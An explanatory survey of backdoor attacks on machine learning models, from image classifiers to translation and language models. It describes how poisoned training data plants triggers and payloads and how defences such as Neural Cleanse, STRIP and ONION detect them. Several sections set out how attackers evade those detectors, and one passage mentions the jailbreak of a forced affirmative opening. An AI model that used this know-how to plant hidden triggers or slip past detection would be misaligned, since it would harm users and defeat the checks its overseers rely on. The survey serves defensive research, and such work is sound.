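# Backdoors in machine learning models beyond classification

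## What is a backdoor in a machine learning model?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce what an attacker wants when the input contains a feature the attacker chose in advance. On every other input, the model behaves normally. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) puts such a rule into a system that translates English into German. The system correctly translates "I want to ask him to reconsider his action". If the surname "Brunson" replaces "him", the German is still fluent but has a derogatory word in place of the name.

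The name is the trigger, the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The derogatory word is the payload, the output the attacker wants from the triggered model. To plant the backdoor, the researchers altered some of the sentence pairs used to train the translation model, putting the name on the English side and the payload on the German side. Each altered pair is a poisoned example, and the poison rate is the share of the training set made up of these examples. The lowest rate they tried was 0.02%, or about 900 of the 4.5 million pairs.

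The trained model produced the payload for 90.3% of the test sentences that contained the name. This percentage is called the attack success rate, and it depends on what counts as producing the payload. Here, an output counted if the word appeared anywhere in it. Clean performance, meaning how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, hardly changed. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations, fell by 0.02 from about 28.

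Let *C* be the clean examples and *P* the poisoned ones. The victim trains on *C* ∪ *P*, and the poison rate is |*P*| / |*C* ∪ *P*|. The difference between this rate and the absolute number of poisoned examples, |*P*|, matters for large models. Earlier work on poisoning the bulk text that language models learn from assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion words and pieces of words. A nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough for the attack to work at every size. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of it.

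The attacker wants the model to produce the payload on inputs with the trigger and to behave like a model without the backdoor on all other inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, describe this as training one model for two tasks: a main task *t*: *X* → *Y* on ordinary inputs, and a backdoor task *t*\*: *X*\* → *Y*\* on inputs with the trigger. For a classifier, a model that picks one label from a short list, success on the backdoor task is simple to define because the output can be compared directly with the attacker's label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, require Pr(*f*(*x*\*) = *y*\*) to be high, for instance above 90%, where *f* is the model, *x*\* a triggered input and *y*\* the attacker's label. Success is harder to check when the output is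 text, because a translation can contain the payload along with many other words, and a payload such as "a flattering summary" has no single string to compare with.

Ordinary testing measures performance on clean inputs, which the attacker takes care to preserve. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagine a user who pays an outside company to train a network, then accepts it if its accuracy on held-back data clears some threshold. In one of their experiments, the network read handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had confirmed was dark in every ordinary image. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly below it. With the pixel present, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at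 least 99.91% of the time. Testing on more held-back images of the same kind would not have revealed the backdoor, since none of them had the pixel. A name like Brunson might appear in a test set by accident, but one bad translation among thousands would barely change the average score.

### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has subtly modified so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for a modification that fools the network, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can pick almost any trigger and train the model to respond to it.

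Prompt injection also does not change the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can therefore write commands into a web page or document and wait for a model to read them.

Untargeted poisoning corrupts the training data to make the model worse for everybody. An early attack on spam filters used junk emails full of words from legitimate mail to teach the filter to throw legitimate mail away. NIST notes that standard accuracy measures usually expose such attacks, because the damage is large and general.

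According to NIST, backdoor attacks are unusual because the attacker must control both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to present the trigger. This requirement applies better to triggers like a sticker or a lit pixel than to words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for example, used names as triggers for a model that summarises news, so victims may supply the trigger themselves by submitting an article that happens to mention the name.

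### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can only add examples to the training data. In December 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied such an attack on face recognition, with an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%, and five were enough when only variations on a single image had to work as the trigger. One dishonest member of a data collection team could supply that many images. The trigger could also be a physical object. In one demonstration, different people wore the same pair of reading glasses, and the system identified each of them as the person the attacker had chosen.

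*BadNets*, from August of the same year, gave the attacker control of the whole training process. The attacker is the company that trains the network, and it can add poisoned examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. It cannot change the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), because the user specifies that. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs when a Post-it-sized sticker was on them. When the researchers put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

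The backdoor also survived further training on clean data, though it weakened. The experiment simulated a second user who retrains the last layers of the American detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13 points. A network retrained from a detector without a backdoor lost 2.5 points.

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training by changing the model's weights directly. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) considers a vendor who sells ready-made networks; "trojan" and "backdoor" are used interchangeably here. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker with less access, who downloads a published model, has none of its training data, and republishes an altered copy. The attack first computes a trigger that strongly activates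 a few neurons. It then constructs artificial inputs to replace the missing training data, and retrains part of the network so that those neurons lead to the payload while other behaviour stays the same. An arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger, because it affected most neurons weakly and evenly, and amplifying that weak effect disrupted the model's other behaviour. Liu, Ma and colleagues altered five models, for tasks from face recognition to driving, in minutes to hours each. The error rate on ordinary test data rose by 2.35 points on average, a more noticeable increase than in the digit experiment, though a buyer without the original model for comparison would probably miss it.

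An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can publish code for a network design with a built-in trigger detector and let other people train it on their own clean data. Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor stored in the weights because it replaces all of them, but it doesn't change the architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a controlled comparison in which researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean images. The architectural backdoor still had a 96.2% success rate, while the rate for a *BadNets*-style backdoor fell below 2%.

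It is much less clear whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, but no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate those branches.

### From images to text

The first poisoned images had wrong labels, so anyone who looked through the training data might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using poisoned examples with correct labels. If the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular picture of a fish for a dog, the attack imperceptibly alters a picture of a dog until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the fish. A human labeller still labels the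 altered picture as a dog. When the network learns to classify that picture as a dog, it tends to classify the fish as a dog too, because their representations are close.

When the researchers retrained only the final layer, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. They note that this setting favoured the attack because the network had more trainable weights than training examples and so was bound to fit every example. When they retrained all the layers, they needed about 50 poisoned images for a success rate of up to 60%. Strictly speaking, this is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, since it changes how the model treats one chosen image and has no trigger that the attacker could add to others. Later researchers combined correct labels with triggers, but needed more poisoned examples.

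Text appeared early in backdoor research, but only as a minor subject. One of the five models in the *Trojaning Attack* judged whether a sentence was positive in attitude. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) focused on text. It attacked a film review classifier built on an LSTM, a type of network that reads words in order. The trigger was a whole sentence inserted into the review, and it worked about 95% of the time at a poison rate of 1%. Someone could still have found the repeated sentence by searching the training data. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using poisoned examples that did not contain the trigger. After 50 examples that never mentioned James Bond were added to a sentiment classifier's training set, the classifier frequently rated texts that did mention him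 as positive. The paper also applied the method to models that generate text, including a translation model that rendered "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

In February 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, presented a programme called TrojAI to prospective participants. It issued the formal call for proposals in May, and work began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get their models from others and never see the training data. Research teams received collections of clean and backdoored models and had to identify which were backdoored. The first models were image classifiers, and by 2024 the collections included large language models.

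### How language models write, and how they learn

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split. For example, the translation system above splits "Brunson" into "Brun" and "son". The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output.

Most models that write text do so by autoregressive generation, one token at a time, each chosen in the light of the prompt and of the tokens already written. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor for each step:

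*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The model stops writing when it chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit. Translation and summarisation systems are sequence-to-sequence models, which map one sequence to another. Many have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output in this way. A chatbot typically uses a single network that continues the text it is given.

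Training such a chatbot takes several stages, and an attacker can tamper with each in a different way. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. NIST notes that some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy listed domains and change their pages without breaking into any system.

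A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Instruction tuning, which NIST calls supervised fine-tuning, keeps training it to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully made set of requests with good responses.

In preference training, people compare responses and mark the better one. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both instruction tuning and preference training may use data from many contributors, any of whom could be the attacker.

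Businesses often take a model that has been through all of this and fine-tune it again on their own data. They inherit whatever earlier contributors put into it, much as the owner of the Swedish sign detector did.

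## What is known about backdoors in classifiers?

A classifier's list of labels is fixed and fairly short. A digit reader has ten, and a large face recognition system may have a few thousand. Each possible backdoor payload is one of these labels, so a defender who suspects a backdoor can test them all. Most well-known defences use the list of labels in some way, though some depend on it much more than others.

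### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) treats a trigger as a shortcut to a label. Making a network without a backdoor classify every image as a 7 requires changing a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor whose payload is 7, a small patch is enough. The defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that produces each label, then checks whether any of these patches is unusually small. Searching for an input pattern that makes the model produce a given payload is called trigger inversion.

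The defender needs the model and some clean images. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a number from 0 (keep the image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Adding the trigger to an image *x* gives, pixel by pixel,

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For each label *y*ₜ, the search adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

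ℓ(*y*ₜ, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, and the loss ℓ is large when the model gives *y*ₜ a low probability. The sum of the mask's values, |*m*|, measures the size of the trigger. The weight λ sets how much size matters, and the researchers adjusted it during the search so that the finished trigger worked on more than 99% of the images.

The search produces one trigger size per label, and an outlier test compares them. It takes the median size, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). If *s* is the size of a label's trigger, the label's anomaly index is

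|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The defender flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored image classifiers. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The test flagged the right label each time, but in one face recognition model it also flagged 23 of the other 1,282 labels. The recovered trigger sometimes differed from the attacker's. In the digit network it was a slightly smaller version of the original white square, in the same place. In a face model from the *Trojaning Attack*, it was in a different part of the image and less than a tenth of the original's size. Even so, when Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each model on images with the recovered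 trigger and correct labels, the original trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six.

The search takes longer when there are more labels. For the face model with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, though a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours. The outlier test does not work with only two labels, because both sizes are equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The test as described could therefore never flag a classifier that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

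The test also needs most labels to be free of backdoors. In a traffic sign network with 43 labels, the test became unreliable once more than eight had their own triggers, even though the search still recovered every trigger. Large triggers also make the test less reliable. When the trigger covered more than about a fifth of a traffic sign image, its size no longer stood out from the sizes for ordinary labels.

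Some later methods avoid checking each label in turn. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes one that looks for a single pattern that makes the model's predictions similar for all images, whatever the predicted label. The amount of computation therefore doesn't grow with the number of labels, but the method still compares lists of label probabilities.

### Testing each input

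*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives, without changing the model. It blends copies of an image with different clean images and runs the model on each blend. When a clean handwritten 8 is blended with other digits, the model's prediction varies. If the 8 has a trigger, the trigger usually survives the blending and the model keeps predicting the attacker's label.

For the *n*th copy, the model gives a probability *y*ᵢ to each of the *M* labels. The entropy of these probabilities is

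*H*ₙ = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

The entropy *H*ₙ is close to 0 when nearly all the probability is on one label, and is highest, at log₂ *M*, when every label is equally likely. STRIP averages *H*ₙ over the copies and rejects the input if the average is too low. Entropy measures how confident the model is about each copy, not whether the copies all get the same label. STRIP works because blending usually makes the model less confident about a clean image as well as changing the label it predicts.

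The defender can choose the threshold without seeing a trigger, by measuring the entropy of clean images and accepting that, say, 1% of them will fall below it. At that setting, with 100 copies per image, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each of three tests on small photographs and traffic signs. In the worst of the main tests, on digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images. STRIP also detected a faint cartoon that covered the whole image, although a trigger of that size would be a problem for Neural Cleanse. For the traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

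Gao and colleagues suggest that a version for text could replace random words instead of blending images. It would still need a probability for each label.

STRIP and Neural Cleanse both work best when the trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that made a classifier label seven kinds of picture, including aeroplanes and cats, as "horse" 98.2% of the time but had much less effect on ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with no triggered examples would probably miss the attack. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) found the same weakness in Neural Cleanse, which caught triggers that worked on every image but flagged labels 0, 1 and 2 when a trigger only changed one label into label 7. Wang and colleagues had proposed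 searching every pair of labels for such cases. That worked in a test on digits, but it multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

### Removing suspicious neurons and training examples

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a method for trying to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger or payload. In the backdoored networks they studied, some neurons were almost inactive on clean inputs but became active when the trigger appeared. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activity. The defender then deletes neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs drops too far, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

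The attack initially succeeded 77% of the time on a network that recognised spoken digits. Fine-tuning alone only reduced this rate to 43.5%, because clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons, so training barely changes them. Pruning alone reduced it to 13% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Combining the two reduced it to 2% and lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker concentrates the backdoor in the neurons that clean inputs use and leaves the inactive neurons in place as decoys for the defender to delete. Pruning the speech network enough to reduce this attack's success rate to 13% also reduced its accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning helps more against this attack because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, and combining it with pruning (fine-pruning) reduced the success rate to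 0%. Fine-pruning worked less well for traffic signs, where the attacker only wanted any wrong label. The attack still succeeded 29% of the time with the ordinary backdoor and 37% with the decoy version.

Fine-Pruning makes little use of the label list. The defender needs a measure of accuracy to know when to stop pruning, and correct answers for fine-tuning. They could find substitutes for both in a model that writes text, though accuracy would be harder to define. The method does not work equally well on every network. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic sign network, performance on clean images dropped rapidly.

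A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. Then, for each label, they:

1. collect the network's internal representation *R*(*x*) of every training example with that label, and subtract the average;
2. find the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition;
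3. score each example by ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average in that direction;
4. delete the examples with the highest scores, removing 1.5 times as many as the largest number they think an attacker might have added.

Finally, they train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The examples labeled "deer", for instance, may be mostly deer, plus a few horses with a trigger and a false label. The method can find the horses because the network has learned to rely on the trigger, which makes its representations of them unusual in a consistent way. The raw pixels do not separate the two groups well enough. Tran and colleagues also prove that the separation must succeed under certain conditions. If the poisoned examples are a share ε of those with the label, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough for the squared distance between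 the two groups' averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. This is 120σ² at 5% poison and 600σ² at 1%, so when poison is rarer, the averages must be farther apart for the guarantee to hold.

They tested the method on a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one run, with 250 poisoned images labeled "deer", the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. The method removed all 250, and after retraining the success rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for a network trained on clean data. In another run, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%.

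Of all these methods, this one probably depends the most on labels, since it must sort the data by label before looking for anything unusual. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same label-by-label procedure for models that process code. The attacks in that study reached a 100% success rate at a poison rate of 1%.

### Text classifiers

An attacker can also hide a trigger in text. Dai and Chen attacked a film review classifier by altering about 100 of its 10,000 training reviews, a poison rate of 1%. They inserted an innocuous remark about having watched a film at random positions, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. The classifier's accuracy on clean reviews stayed within 2 percentage points of the original.

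Later attacks used shorter triggers, such as the meaningless word "cf". *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) recounts that such a backdoor survived when users fine-tuned the pretrained model that contained it. Other attackers used grammar as the trigger instead of a particular word. They paraphrased sentences to fit a template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the rare-word, fixed-sentence and grammatical attacks, along with one that imitated Biblical prose, at poison rates of 5% to 10%.

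A word like "cf" is easy to notice because it doesn't belong in the sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turn this into a filter. They use a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the sentence's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the wording improbable. They then remove one word at a time and compute the perplexity again. If *p*₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and *p*ᵢ its perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is

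*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

The filter deletes words that score above a threshold before the sentence reaches the classifier. In one example from the paper, a review contained the phrase "frowns on mn more than a few faces". The filter deleted the trigger "mn". It also mistakenly deleted the word "screen" from earlier in the sentence, but this did no harm.

Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. Many attacks still partly worked. For a rare-word attack on a film review classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Almost two-thirds of the remaining successes came from sentences in which ONION had missed the trigger. When ONION removed the trigger, the rate was about 18%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate for the same classifier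 fell only from 100% to about 76%, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence rarely makes it more fluent.

Attackers have found ways around filters that remove odd words from a text. *BadPre* (2021) put two trigger words side by side, and the filter usually removed only one of them. Grammatical triggers leave no odd word to remove, so defenders have to rewrite the sentence. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that translating the sentence into another language and back and changing its syntax each removed many of these triggers. Afane and colleagues attacked a medical classifier using "fever", an ordinary word in a list of symptoms, as the trigger to push the diagnosis towards high blood pressure.

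Their own defence measures how much the score for the target label falls when a word is removed, averages this over the training examples with that label, and discards examples that contain the most influential words. They report that it detects both older triggers and those that fit their context. But it needs a target label, whereas ONION uses only the input. Apart from the choice of threshold, ONION would work the same way on the inputs of a model that translates or writes text.

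### What TrojAI found

The experiments so far mostly tested a defence on backdoors that its own designers had built or reproduced. In TrojAI, test teams, including one at NIST, built the models, and separate research teams submitted detectors, which the test teams ran on models they had kept hidden. After the first round of image classifiers, in June 2020, the programme moved on to sentiment classifiers in March 2021, then to models that label names in text or answer questions. By the end of 2022 it had also covered object detection and classifiers that look for malware in PDF files. The final report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

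According to Reese and colleagues, two main ways of detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar models. Its accuracy falls considerably on large models, because the traces of the backdoor are statistically insignificant among so many weights. Trigger inversion, the approach of Neural Cleanse, takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

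Neither approach transferred well between domains. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took significant work even when the basic idea stayed the same. This is a good reason to be cautious about a defence with excellent results on digits and traffic signs. Most of the results above come from models about the size of those used for these tasks.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it as a trigger. The 23 extra labels that Neural Cleanse flagged in the face model may be an example. Wang and colleagues found that small patches could also produce those labels, which they described as more vulnerable than the rest. A scan that recovers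 a small, effective trigger has found a real weakness, but it can't show whether anyone planted it. That distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a supplier is malicious, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants a safe model, since both kinds of weakness need fixing.

### Attackers who know the defence

It is well established that an attacker can easily plant a backdoor in a classifier with little effect on its performance on clean inputs. There is also good evidence that defenders can find or disable the simplest kind of backdoor, in which one small, fixed trigger makes the classifier give the same label to any input. Researchers disagree about how much this helps against an attacker who knows the published defenses.

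An attacker can evade a defence with little loss of attack success or accuracy. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added a term to the attacker's training that made the entropies of clean and triggered images almost identical, so STRIP could no longer use entropy to distinguish them. The attack's success rate fell from 99.97% to 95.16%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 99.12% to 97.36%.

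Neural Cleanse has also missed backdoors. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adjusted the opacity of its triggers, and the target label's anomaly index stayed between 0.09 and 1.76 on six image datasets, below the threshold of 2 for flagging a label. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) hid the backdoor in the network's design and also stayed under the threshold, whichever label it targeted. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), a restricted version of the Neural Cleanse search flagged the wrong label on a backdoored ImageNet classifier. It gave "pencil sharpener" an anomaly index of 3.05, and the trigger it recovered for the correct label had a success rate of 0%.

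These results come from researchers who were presenting new attacks and had good reason to choose settings that favoured them. Some defenders have responded with better searches, but triggers that are not patches pose a more basic difficulty. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing searches look for a fixed pattern in the input, and so miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that these searches also look for a trigger that works on images of every class. If an attacker's trigger breaks either assumption, running the same search with more computation will not find it.

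A negative result from any of these scans is weak evidence that a classifier is clean, because it only rules out the kinds of trigger that the scan can represent. Liu and colleagues also could not rule out that an attacker might choose weights from which fine-tuning would never remove the backdoor. Some defences for classifiers have proven guarantees, such as training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote on the label. These defences limit the damage from poisoned data, but they do not check a finished model that somebody else has trained.

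## What changes when the output is text of any length?

Chen and colleagues call the output space of a translation model "infinite and discrete". It is discrete because every output is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary *V* of |*V*| tokens. There are |*V*|ⁿ possible outputs of length *n*, so the total is countably infinite if *n* has no limit. Real systems limit the length, which makes the number finite but still enormous. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, consider a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and outputs of about 100 tokens, which gives 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible outputs.

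A defender can no longer try every payload. For the face classifier with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label. At that speed, searching for a trigger for every one-token payload would take more than eight days, and doing the same for every two-token payload would take over a thousand years.

It is also harder to define a wrong output for text, because a question can have many good answers, whereas an image of a stop sign has one correct label. Ghitu and Wicker compare two pieces of advice on cleaning a kitchen surface. One begins "You should clean" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins "To sanitize" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which is dangerous. The change from "You" to "To" is harmless, so a defence doesn't need to prevent it. In a laboratory procedure, however, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could matter even if every other word stayed the same.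 They therefore separate stability, a guarantee against any change, from validity, a guarantee against a specified harmful output. They argue that the two largely coincide when the output is one of a short list of labels.

Finally, the model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, so a backdoor may need to change only the first few tokens to change a long answer. Ghitu and Wicker point out that many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, work by changing the opening from "Sorry, I cannot help" to "Sure, I can help".

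### Is a larger output space harder to attack?

Chen and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor is harder when the output is text of any length, because the payload is one of an enormous number of possible outputs. Their results don't clearly support this. Their keyword attack worked at a poison rate of 0.02%, against 1% for Dai and Chen's attack on a film review classifier, but it used about 900 poisoned examples against about 100. The models, datasets and triggers also differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the output space.

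The way language models learn is a better reason to doubt the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, write the training loss as a sum over single tokens. For an input *x* and a desired output *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, it is

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each term in the training loss is a classification problem with |*V*| possible labels. The earlier tokens come from the training example, so the model is given the correct preceding tokens at every step. To plant a payload of *m* tokens, the attacker has to teach the model *m* of these classifications, not pick out one of |*V*|ᵐ sequences. The attacker already knows the payload and writes it into the poisoned examples.

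Repetition also helps the model learn the payload. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 10% of them contain the same payload, and training passes over the data three times. *ConfGuard* points out that the model then sees the payload 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. The model is likely to memorise the payload, and can then predict the rest of it from the first few words.

The attacker has to teach the model to produce the payload only when the trigger is present. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes plants no backdoor, while adding clean examples can make the backdoor reliable. The clean examples must have the same task and format as the poisoned ones. If every training example contains both the trigger and the payload, the data don't determine whether the payload depends on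 the trigger or on something else about the task. The paper uses a toy model to show how clean examples can resolve this ambiguity.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a theorem about attacks in which information about the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates on a share ε₀ of the others. Anyone who trains the model can then recognise triggers by checking whether the payload appears, with an error rate of at most max(ε₀, ε₁). Planting the backdoor therefore amounts to learning the trigger condition, so a condition that no efficient method can learn cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested such a condition on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the attack did no better than chance. The theorem holds for any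 number of possible outputs, but it assumes an efficient test for whether the backdoor has activated.

Long payloads can still be harder to plant in practice. At a poison rate of 0.2%, Chen and colleagues got a single offensive word into 96.7% of triggered translations. When they tried to make the model output a whole political slogan, the best of six ways of poisoning the data worked 46% of the time with the trigger at a random position and 99.5% of the time with the trigger as the first word. The model could evidently produce the slogan, so the difficulty was probably detecting the trigger in other positions.

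### The statistical theory

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove conditions under which poisoning succeeds, starting with two-label classifiers. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training examples, adds the same vector η to each input, and sets each label to 0. The attack counts as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean inputs and on inputs with η added both shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs, up to a constant factor.

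For a sufficiently long η and a common choice of loss, they prove that

error on clean inputs ≤ (*R* + *Ch*) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (*R* + *Ch*) / ρ

*R* is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which normally falls as the training set grows, and *C* is a constant. The term *h* measures overlap as the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average for its label, measured in the trigger's direction. If many clean inputs lie that far out, the model may confuse them with triggered ones. Dividing by ρ makes the second bound weaker when poison is rare.

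The best trigger therefore points in the direction where clean data vary least. For normally distributed data, the trigger's squared length must still grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, *h* is zero and a trigger of any size works. The single bright pixel in the *BadNets* digit experiment was such a trigger because that pixel was dark in every ordinary image.

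Wang, Kundu and colleagues extend only this last case to generative models, where the model learns a probability distribution over outputs *Y* for each input *x*. Since no clean input contains the trigger, clean and poisoned examples never share an input. At a clean input, the correct distribution given the poisoned data is

(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*, *Y*) / ((1 − ρ) *p*(*x*)) = *p*(*Y* | *x*)

where *p* describes the clean data. The poison has no effect on what the model should learn there. At a triggered input, the model should learn the attacker's distribution, and a model that learns the whole mixture well will do both. The number of possible outputs doesn't enter this step. It could matter to the proof's other assumption, that the model learns the poisoned mixture about as quickly as it would learn clean data.

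This theory does not yet explain backdoors in language models. It covers a fixed vector added in an unused direction, and nobody has shown that a rare word acts like one inside a language model, let alone a topic or a writing style. The theory also keeps ρ fixed as the data grow and doesn't establish what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero. That case matters for pretraining, because Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for their largest model. The only generative model in the experiments drew handwritten digits. The researchers gave it an eleventh class label, "10", paired with pictures of a 7 with a square patch, and it learned to draw them.

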